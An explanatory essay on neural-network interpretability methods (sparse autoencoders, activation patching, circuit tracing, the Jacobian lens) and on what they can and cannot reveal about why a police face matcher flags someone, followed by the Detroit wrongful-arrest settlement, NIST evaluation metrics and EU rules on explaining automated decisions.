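Diniz and Schwartz conclude that glasses and hats are relevant to recognition in these networks. They think the networks learned to use them because people tend to wear the same accessories in different photographs, and they warn that this could cause errors in surveillance, where people may dress differently. This is plausible, but the experiment does not show it, because the researchers never tested whether removing someone's glasses, or changing the hidden units that responded to them, would alter a match.

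The information may also be carried over from the input. Glasses are visible in the pixels, and for most attributes accuracy was already near its peak after the first few layers. Diniz and Schwartz consider the possibility that these layers have so many activations that almost any simple attribute can be read from them. Applying the same classifiers to an untrained network would help test this.

Probe accuracy for blur, pale skin and mouth position fell in the deeper layers. *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?* (2019) found a similar change during training. Information about identity increased in the final layer, while information about age, sex and head angle decreased. Training thus seems to remove some information that does not help identify people. But some of it remains, and a probe cannot show whether the network uses it.

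### Changing the activations

Researchers can test whether a network uses the information in its activations by changing them and watching the output. The toy network's three activations are 2, 1 and 0 for the person in the office, and 1, 2 and 0 for the same person elsewhere. A researcher can run the network on the office photograph, replace the first set of activations with the second, and let the network compute its output from those. The wall probe's reading changes from 1 to 0, while the face is still there.

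Rule A: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 = 1

Rule B: 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 = 0

A's output stays at 1, so it does not depend on the wall. B's output falls from 1 to 0, so it does. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the effect of such an intervention as

IE = m(x | do(a = a′)) − m(x)

Here m(x) is the output for the original input, a is the activation or group of activations being tested, and a′ is its value for another input. "Do" means the researcher sets the value by hand. The effect is 0 for rule A and −1 for rule B.

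The result depends on which activations the researcher overwrites. If the researcher changes only h1, from 2 to 1, both rules give 0.5, as if both depended equally on the wall. No photograph produces these activations together, because it would have to show half a face in front of half a wall. Overwriting activations can therefore create unfamiliar conditions, just as black patches do in a picture.

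The wall adds 1 to h1 and subtracts 1 from h2, so the arrow (1, −1) represents it. The face adds 1 to both, so its arrow is (1, 1). Subtracting the wall's arrow from the activations (2, 1) gives (1, 2), which is the right replacement. When researchers have a particular feature in mind, they can estimate its arrow by comparing photographs with and without that feature. They need another method to find features that nobody has thought of.

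### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that looks for such arrows without labels. It takes the activations of one layer, converts them into a much longer list in which most entries are zero, and tries to reconstruct the activations from that list. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard formulas. With a for the activations, they are

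z = ReLU(W₁a + c₁)

â = W₂z + c₂

The first step produces the long list z, and the second produces the reconstruction â. Many papers call the entries of z features. Others call them latents, which avoids implying that each one corresponds to a property of the input. Each latent has its own vector, a column of W₂. The second step multiplies each active latent's vector by that latent's value, sums the results, and adds a constant to get the reconstruction.

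Training adjusts both tables of weights to make the following error small over many inputs:

L = |a − â|² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term measures how far the reconstruction is from the original. The second adds up the values of the latents, so it favours solutions in which few of them are active. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse.

For the toy network, two latents are enough to reconstruct h1 and h2 exactly:

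z₁ = 0.5h1 + 0.5h2 − 0.5

z₂ = 0.5h1 − 0.5h2 + 0.5

(h1, h2) = z₁ × (1, 1) + z₂ × (1, −1) + (0, 1)

These latents are the outputs of rules A and B, so the first equals the face and the second equals the wall. Setting z₂ to zero for the person in the office gives (1, 1) + (0, 1) = (1, 2), which removes the wall as before.

Training may not find this solution. An autoencoder could reduce the second term by making the latents small and the arrows long. To prevent this, Marks and colleagues fix the length of every arrow at 1. The arrows (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a length of √2, so when they are shortened to 1, each active latent must rise from 1 to 1.41. The penalty for the photograph of the person in the office is then 2.83λ. A third latent, ReLU(2h1 − 2), with the arrow (1, 0), could represent the person and the wall together. Its value would be 2 for this photograph, so the penalty would be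 only 2λ, and the reconstruction would still be exact.

If the autoencoder has room for a third latent, the formula therefore favours one for "the person in the office". The wall latent is then active only when the person is absent. A researcher who set that latent to zero for the office photograph would see no change in rule B's output and wrongly conclude that the match did not depend on the wall.

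### Removing a gender cue

Marks and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders for every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, with 64 times as many latents as activations. The reconstructions did not capture 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. They kept the uncaptured part as a separate "error" for each layer, so the latents and errors together still produced the model's exact output.

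To find a circuit, the researchers estimated how much altering each latent or error would change the output, then kept those whose effect exceeded a threshold. They selected the connections between them in the same way. Running the model once for every latent would take too long, so they approximated the effects with a ten-step version of integrated gradients.

The researchers first applied the method to grammar. The model had to choose between "has" and "have" after phrases such as "the secretaries near the cars". Fewer than 100 latents and errors accounted for most of the model's performance on such tasks, whereas about 1,500 ordinary hidden units accounted for only half. But one 86-part circuit that the researchers examined by hand reproduced only 21% of the performance.

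They then used a circuit to remove a shortcut from a classifier. They had trained the classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. As with the toy network and the person always photographed in the office, the data could not show whether profession or gender was the intended feature.

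The circuit for this classifier contained 67 latents. The researchers looked at the texts that activated each one most strongly, and at the words whose probability changed most when they removed it. They judged 55 latents irrelevant to the profession, including some that promoted words associated with women, and set all 55 to zero. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

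| Classifier | Right about profession | Output agrees with gender | Right about profession in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Without the 55 latents | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Without them, after more training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

In this test, a classifier that ignored gender would match it about 50% of the time. Removing the latents brought the rate close to that, and further training on the same one-sided data did not bring the shortcut back. This is strong evidence that the original classifier depended on gender, because removing the information changed its answers as expected. When the researchers instead removed 55 ordinary hidden units, which they chose using the balanced data, accuracy rose only to 75.5%.

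The method doesn't require balanced data, but it needs a person who can recognise an irrelevant latent. That was relatively easy here because the researchers had built the gender cue into the data, and "she" clearly does not describe a profession. In a face matcher, a latent that represents light from the left might be hard to distinguish from one that represents the shape of a cheek.

### Tracing an answer in a large model

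Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) applied similar methods to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model released in 2024. A language model contains attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and ordinary layers of hidden units, which process each token separately. In *Circuit Tracing*, the researchers built a replacement model that kept the attention layers but used a "cross-layer transcoder" in place of the ordinary ones. The transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the output of the layers it replaces instead of reconstructing its own input, and each of its latents can contribute to all later layers. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million latents, with about 235 active for each token.

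The replacement is far from perfect. For a smaller model with 18 layers, it chose the same next token as the original in 50% of the test cases. The test left out the easiest cases by including only those in which the original was right but less than 80% confident. For Haiku, the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the smaller model.

To study one answer, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing part of each layer's output back in as an "error node" and copy the attention patterns from the original model, so that the output matches the original's exactly. With the attention patterns fixed, each latent's input is the sum of earlier parts' activations, each multiplied by a weight. The researchers draw these contributions as connections in a graph. Even a short prompt can have millions of connections, so they keep only the most influential parts. This typically leaves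 a tenth of the parts and reduces the amount of behaviour explained by 20%.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Haiku completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the paper's attribution graph, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas. The Texas latents and latents for the word "capital" then activated others that promote "Austin". The graph also showed a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model combined a two-step inference with a shortcut.

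The researchers tested this explanation in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but hardly affected the latents that promote naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas latents with California ones, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The output therefore depended on the intermediate step, and a written explanation from the model could not have established this.

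Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also stress that the published cases are successes and that even these explain only a small part of what the model does.

Some failures come from the error nodes. When a prompt asked for malicious software in deliberately garbled spelling, the graph at the garbled words consisted almost entirely of error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. Other failures come from the fixed attention patterns. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the model chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to latents that mark B as the correct option, but did not show how the model had identified B as correct.

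The replacement model may also reach the same output as the original model by different steps. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew with each layer. A graph is therefore a hypothesis that researchers have to test in the original model. Outside researchers can use the software described in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) to produce such graphs for models with public weights.

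### Activations as words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces a method that needs no autoencoder. It describes the activations in a middle layer by the words they make the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. The researchers calculate how a small change in the layer's activations, h, affects the activations in the final layer, and average this over 1,000 prompts and all later positions:

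J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h

The Jacobian lens multiplies the layer's activations by J, then applies the model's own last step, which turns activations into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens form a readable list. The method is named after the Jacobian, the mathematical term for a table of such rates of change.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. In the middle layers, the list of words read from the hidden units includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic notes that this reading is only a correlation, because the pattern could reflect a step that takes place elsewhere. The researchers therefore replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6.

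Another experiment shows that the model may use the same information for one output and not for another. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for the language of the passage, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A successful intervention therefore establishes the basis of only the output the researchers tested.

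Anthropic estimates that the patterns the lens finds make up less than a tenth of the model's activity. When the researchers removed the strongest of these patterns throughout the text, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it failed at nearly all tasks that required several steps of reasoning. In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers. In one example it identified a picture of a face, but there might be no word for a faint colour cast or a particular pattern of blur.

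### Do simpler methods work as well?

Sparse autoencoders have drawn serious criticism, some of it from researchers who had hoped to use them. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoder latents were worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in user requests when the test requests differed from the training data. Because of this and related results, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

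Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion from a broader set of tests. Autoencoders at first seemed good at finding misleading correlations in data, but simple methods without them did about as well. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers write that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong method for comparison. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also notes that several earlier successes, including the removal of the gender cue, each rest on a single detailed example.

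One reply is that a probe works only for a feature that someone has already named and labelled. If an officer suspects that the matcher is responding to the wall, a probe takes less work, but it will not discover that the matcher responds to a camera's colour cast. *Position* (2025) makes this case in its subtitle, "Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns". Kantamneni and colleagues also leave open whether autoencoders are useful for other tasks. The DeepMind result also concerns detection, and better detection of a feature would not show that the network uses it. The finding about misleading correlations is more damaging, because discovering unknown shortcuts is the main reason to prefer autoencoders.

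### Different latents from the same activations

Two autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn largely different latents, which we wouldn't expect if latents were the true building blocks of a network's computation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) varied only the random starting weights. When they trained autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared between training runs. Autoencoders trained with the loss formula above were more stable across runs than a popular newer type. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the latents are a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features a model uses.

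In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the instability matters less than one might expect from the 30% figure. The latents that reappeared in other training runs accounted for most of the success in reconstructing the activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or wording. Their directions changed from run to run but stayed within much the same region of the space of activations.

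In the toy network, for example, one autoencoder has latents for the face and the wall, and another also has a third latent for both together. Their arrows lie in the same plane, and both reconstruct h1 and h2 exactly. However, setting the wall latent to zero removes the wall from the office photograph in only one of them. A stable region is therefore little help in removing one feature, which requires the right arrow. Repeating the test with several autoencoders would at least show whether the result depends on the choice of autoencoder. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) proposes a statistical test intended to limit false discoveries among the selected latents.

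### The cost of finding a circuit

A model with n parts has 2ⁿ possible circuits, since a circuit can include or leave out each part. For the 67 latents in the gender circuit alone, that is about 148 billion billion combinations. This makes searching for a circuit difficult, even though checking one combination on one input takes only a single run with the other parts switched off.

Barceló and colleagues' method of turning any logical formula into a network suggests that no shortcut will always work. Suppose that all the inputs of such a network are 1, and that switching one off sets it to 0. Determining whether any selection of inputs makes the output 1 then means determining whether any combination of true and false values satisfies the formula, which is the best-known NP-complete problem. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham study this kind of question in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit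 Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025). *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which cites their work, is about automatic searches whose results come with mathematical guarantees.

Researchers avoid the full search by using approximations. Marks and colleagues rank parts by their estimated individual effects. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents CircuitLasso, a method whose computation grows with the number of pairs of locations examined. L locations form L(L − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 locations form 4,950. Such methods are practical, and the hardness again concerns only the worst case. But an approximate search may miss the smallest circuit, or parts that matter only in combination, like the face and the wall in rule C.

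There may be no single right circuit for a behaviour. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that different ways of analysing the same behaviour can lead to different circuits. A search can also find a circuit that the full model mostly does not use, as Drori's pronoun circuits show.

### Images and face matchers

Most of this work concerns language models, but researchers have begun to extend it to images. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to vision transformers. It requires explanations that people can understand, test in controlled experiments, and use to change the model's behaviour precisely. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which examines an aircraft classifier, cites the principle that researchers should not interpret a latent only by the pictures that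 activate it most. If those pictures all show one person in one office, for example, the latent could respond to the person, the office or both.

*SCOUT* (2026), which aims to find and edit concepts in stored face embeddings, describes earlier work of this kind in face recognition as limited. It names FaceMINT, a tool that divides face representations into latents and lets researchers change them, as the closest predecessor. According to *SCOUT*, the field still lacks a complete procedure for discovering, validating and changing concepts in embeddings.

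Such a procedure could answer the officer's question directly. In the earlier example with two-entry embeddings, the gallery photographs (1, 0) and (−0.28, 0.96) were equally similar to the still, (0.6, 0.8). Setting the second entry, which represents the wall, to zero in all three changes the similarity to 1 for the first photograph and −1 for the second, so only the first matches without the wall. In a real matcher, the supplier would have to provide the embeddings, and someone would have to find which combination of their 512 entries, if any, responds to the wall.

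## Acting on an answer whose basis is unknown

A police officer usually has to act on a face match long before anyone could analyse the embeddings behind it, so the practical choice is to look for evidence that does not come from the network. A police force that buys a face matcher can also limit what the network sees, demand tests with altered pictures, or insist on a model that people can read directly. Detroit's rules rely mainly on independent evidence, and the city agreed to enforce them when it settled a lawsuit over a wrongful arrest.

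### The arrest of Robert Williams

In 2018 a security camera filmed a suspected shoplifter at a Shinola watch store in Detroit. A face recognition search wrongly flagged Robert Williams's driving licence photo as a likely match, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. Police arrested him outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours. The American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him, called this the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to result from a false face match, as quoted in Open Casebook's *Settlement Agreement in Williams v. City of Detroit*.

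Williams sued the city, its police chief and a detective. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, his complaint alleged that the police had searched with a blurry image. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* adds the allegation that the detective misled a magistrate by leaving information out of the warrant application, and says that the city had no face recognition policy at the time. The court did not rule on these allegations because the case ended in June 2024 with a settlement, in which the city admitted no liability, and a voluntary dismissal (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice*, 2024).

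The settlement covers how the police use a match but doesn't address why this one was wrong. Blur or a real resemblance could have caused the error, and the case is not evidence that background cues mislead police face matchers.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to face recognition errors as of March 2026. In one, police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking. She was eight months pregnant, and the surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not. Police would have caught the mistake by comparing her with the footage, even without knowing why the system had matched her.

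### What the investigator sees

The settlement includes the form on which Detroit's examiners now report a match. It shows the original image, the version used in the search and the photograph of the lead side by side. Below these, it lists any enhancements to the image, how many photographs the search returned, how many photographs of the lead are in the database, and personal details such as name and address. The form has no field for a similarity score or the basis for the match, so the investigator learns even less about the match than an officer given a name and a score.

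The examiners must also list anything in the searched image that could make the result less reliable. The police manual's examples are low light, low pixel density, the angle of the face and partial covering. These all concern how clearly the face can be seen, not what is behind it.

Two examiners and a supervisor have to approve the lead before the investigator receives it. This offers some protection against a background cue, because the examiners should notice if a wall in the background has moved a stranger who looks very different from the suspect up the list. They are much less likely to notice an error when the stranger looks like the suspect, and a search that works as intended picks out people who look like the suspect.

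### Why a match is only a lead

The form warns that the result is not a positive identification, partly because the right person may not be in the database, in which case every candidate is wrong. The manual therefore requires "additional independent reliable evidence" for an arrest, such as phone data or DNA. A match followed by a lineup identification is not enough, and investigators may not hold a photo lineup without other reliable evidence against the suspect.

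The rule about lineups is useful because a witness, though a separate source of information, may pick the lead for the same reason the search did, his resemblance to the culprit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lead has a 50% chance of being the culprit, or odds of 1 to 1. A phone record that is ten times as likely for the culprit as for an innocent person raises the odds to 10 to 1, or 91%. A witness who picks the culprit 60% of the time and an innocent stranger 6% of the time would provide equally strong evidence if the lead had been chosen without regard to his looks. Because the search selected him for looking like the culprit, the witness might pick him 40% of the time even if he is innocent. The witness's choice then raises the odds only to 60 to 40, or a 60% chance that he is the culprit.

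If the match depended on the wall instead, the lead might not resemble the culprit, and the witness would be more likely to reject him. But other evidence would become weaker. For example, an investigator might learn that the man works in the building where the camera filmed the culprit. This would not independently confirm the match if the network had matched his photograph because it showed a wall in that building, since both would reflect the fact that he works there. The investigator therefore needs some idea of what a match depends on to judge whether other evidence is independent of it.

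DNA from the scene does not have this problem. Because it is independent of the face match, it can expose a false match whatever the cause, even when the matcher is completely closed. But it does not correct the network, and some cases have no such evidence. The rule also works only if the police follow it. The settlement required an audit of earlier cases, from February 2017 to August 2023, to find arrests and warrants that had followed a face match without independent evidence. The court can enforce the agreement for four years, until June 2028.

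### What NIST's evaluations measure

To judge a matcher, a buyer will probably look at the results of the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, run by the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Suppliers submit their algorithms and advertise the results, as IDEMIA Public Security (2026) did in August for the one-to-many part, which tests searches of a gallery.

For such searches, NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) uses two error rates:

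FNIR(N, R, T) = share of searches for people in the gallery that miss the right person

FPIR(N, T) = share of searches for people not in the gallery that return somebody anyway

N is the number of people in the gallery, R is the number of candidates that someone examines, and T is the threshold. T is above zero in what NIST calls identification and zero in investigation, where the system returns candidates for every search and a person has to judge them. In an investigation, every search for someone who is not in the gallery therefore returns false candidates, which is consistent with the warning on the Detroit form.

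ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that algorithms from NEC missed 0.15% of the people in the gallery at a threshold where about one in 1,000 searches for people outside the gallery returned a false match (an FPIR of 0.001).

The one-to-one part, which compares pairs of photographs, has even smaller rates, but a police force could easily misread them. According to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, an algorithm from Iris ID missed 1.08% of true pairs of border photographs when the threshold let through one in a million false pairs. If errors were independent and the police searched a gallery of a million people at that threshold, the chance of at least one false match for somebody outside the gallery would be

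1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

These rates measure how often a matcher is right or wrong, not which features it used. A matcher that used only the wall would do badly when a person's two photographs came from different places, so a low error rate on such photographs rules it out. The matcher could still be using the face and giving some weight to a shared background. Detecting that would require testing photographs of strangers against the same wall and reporting the result separately from the overall rate. NIST already separates some conditions, such as heads turned by 45 degrees or more, and a buyer could ask for a similar category for shared backgrounds.

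### Restricting and testing the matcher

Most face matchers already crop the picture tightly, and a police force could go further by masking everything around the face before running a search. Prosecutors would be able to see the change because Detroit's form shows the original and edited images together. However, people in Kumar and colleagues' experiment made more errors when they saw only the face, and a network trained on unmasked photographs may respond to the mask itself.

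A gallery in which every photograph has the same plain backdrop is another form of control, because a wall in the officer's still cannot then make one person a closer match than another. Detroit's main database combines images from local, state and federal agencies, so their backdrops may differ.

A buyer can make the contract depend on a perturbation test that varies both the person and the background, instead of removing the background. This lets the supplier keep the weights secret. But the test covers only the cues that someone thought to vary, and only one version of the software. A retrained matcher needs a new test because a new random seed alone can change how a network behaves. Detroit's police must tell the city's Board of Police Commissioners about software upgrades. An upgrade would be a good time to repeat the test, although the police manual does not require a test.

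### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers in fields such as criminal justice and healthcare should build models that are interpretable from the start instead of trying to explain black boxes. Rudin claims that relying on such explanations is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm.

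The difference matters because an explanation is often a second, simpler model, which can fail to match the model it explains, as LIME's weighted sum failed to match rule C. An interpretable model avoids this problem because people read the same model that makes the decision.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) similarly recommends aiming for an interpretable model that is as accurate as the black box. Machine learning developed around low-stakes problems such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, but in a high-stakes decision a single error may be too many. The paper notes that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model, and questions whether a high-stakes decision ever requires a black box.

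Critics reply that readable models are less accurate, and early face matchers that used hand-chosen measurements did make more mistakes than trained networks do. That comparison probably exaggerates the loss of accuracy, because a readable matcher built today could use much better methods. Gao and colleagues' more recent sparse language models are readable, but they needed far more computation than ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers could keep them interpretable up to roughly the size of a face matcher, so size alone might not rule out a readable face matcher. But these models worked with computer code, in which a bracket or a quotation mark is already a separate unit, while a photograph has no such units for a nose or a wall. Rudin herself says only that interpretable models could potentially replace black boxes in computer vision.

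It is therefore uncertain how much accuracy a readable face matcher would lose, but a police force can work out how much loss it could accept. If the readable model produces k times as many false matches, examiners have to recognise and discard more than 1 − 1/k of them for it to be an improvement. That means more than half if there are twice as many false matches, and more than two thirds if there are three times as many. Reading the model would help examiners catch a match that depended on the wall, but not a match to a close lookalike, because that would depend on the face, as it should.

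### What EU law requires

People in the European Union have some legal right to know how a system reached a decision about them. In the leading case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, C-203/22), a woman in Austria could not get a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because an automated assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. Yet the information the company gave her showed very good credit standing. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a person in her position a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied".

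The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a company cannot satisfy the law by handing over a complex formula or describing every step. The company must provide an explanation even if the system is complex. The court suggests it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see.

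This right covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It would not normally cover a police match that several people review, and police investigations in the EU mostly fall under a separate directive instead of the GDPR.

The EU AI Act is more relevant to police searches. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes systems that identify people remotely, live or from a recording, but not those that only verify a claimed identity. Article 13 requires suppliers to make high-risk systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it properly. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also requires suppliers to assess, in their technical documentation, what measures would help users interpret the output.

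Article 86, as reprinted in *EU AI Act*, gives a person affected by a decision the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the law allows exceptions. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI, the right also applies when a human takes part in the decision.

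The European Union's Digital Omnibus amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed Article 13 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of product safety law, such as many medical devices. Systems in use before these dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but suppliers and users of those intended for public authorities, such as the police, must comply by 2 August 2030.

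The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms that the Act's general starting date remained 2 August 2026. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III uses as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is uncertain whether anyone can use the right before then. Since Article 86 covers only Annex III, it gives no right to a patient whose doctor relies on a network that is high-risk only as a medical device.

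### Whether the explanation would mention the wall

A police force could probably satisfy Article 86 without knowing the basis of a match. It could tell a suspect that a search had produced his name, that two examiners had confirmed the resemblance, and that phone records had placed him near the shop. This explanation would describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and it would be true whether the network had relied on his face or on the wall.

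The supplier's technical documentation might reveal more, because it must include all test reports and describe foreseeable unintended outcomes. If the supplier has tested the effect of swapping backgrounds, the results should be there, but the Act does not require that test. The Act requires suppliers to give the documentation to the authorities on request, but not to the officer or the suspect.

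The standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* comes closest to requiring a company to disclose the basis of an output, because explaining how different data would have changed the result describes that basis. It works well for credit scores, which combine named items such as age and address. For a match between two photographs, a company could say that it had compared them and that a different photograph would have given a different result. That would be true but useless. If the company said the network had compared the faces when the match actually depended on a wall in the photograph, the explanation would be false, and the company might not know. To find out, it would have to replace the wall in the image and run the search again.
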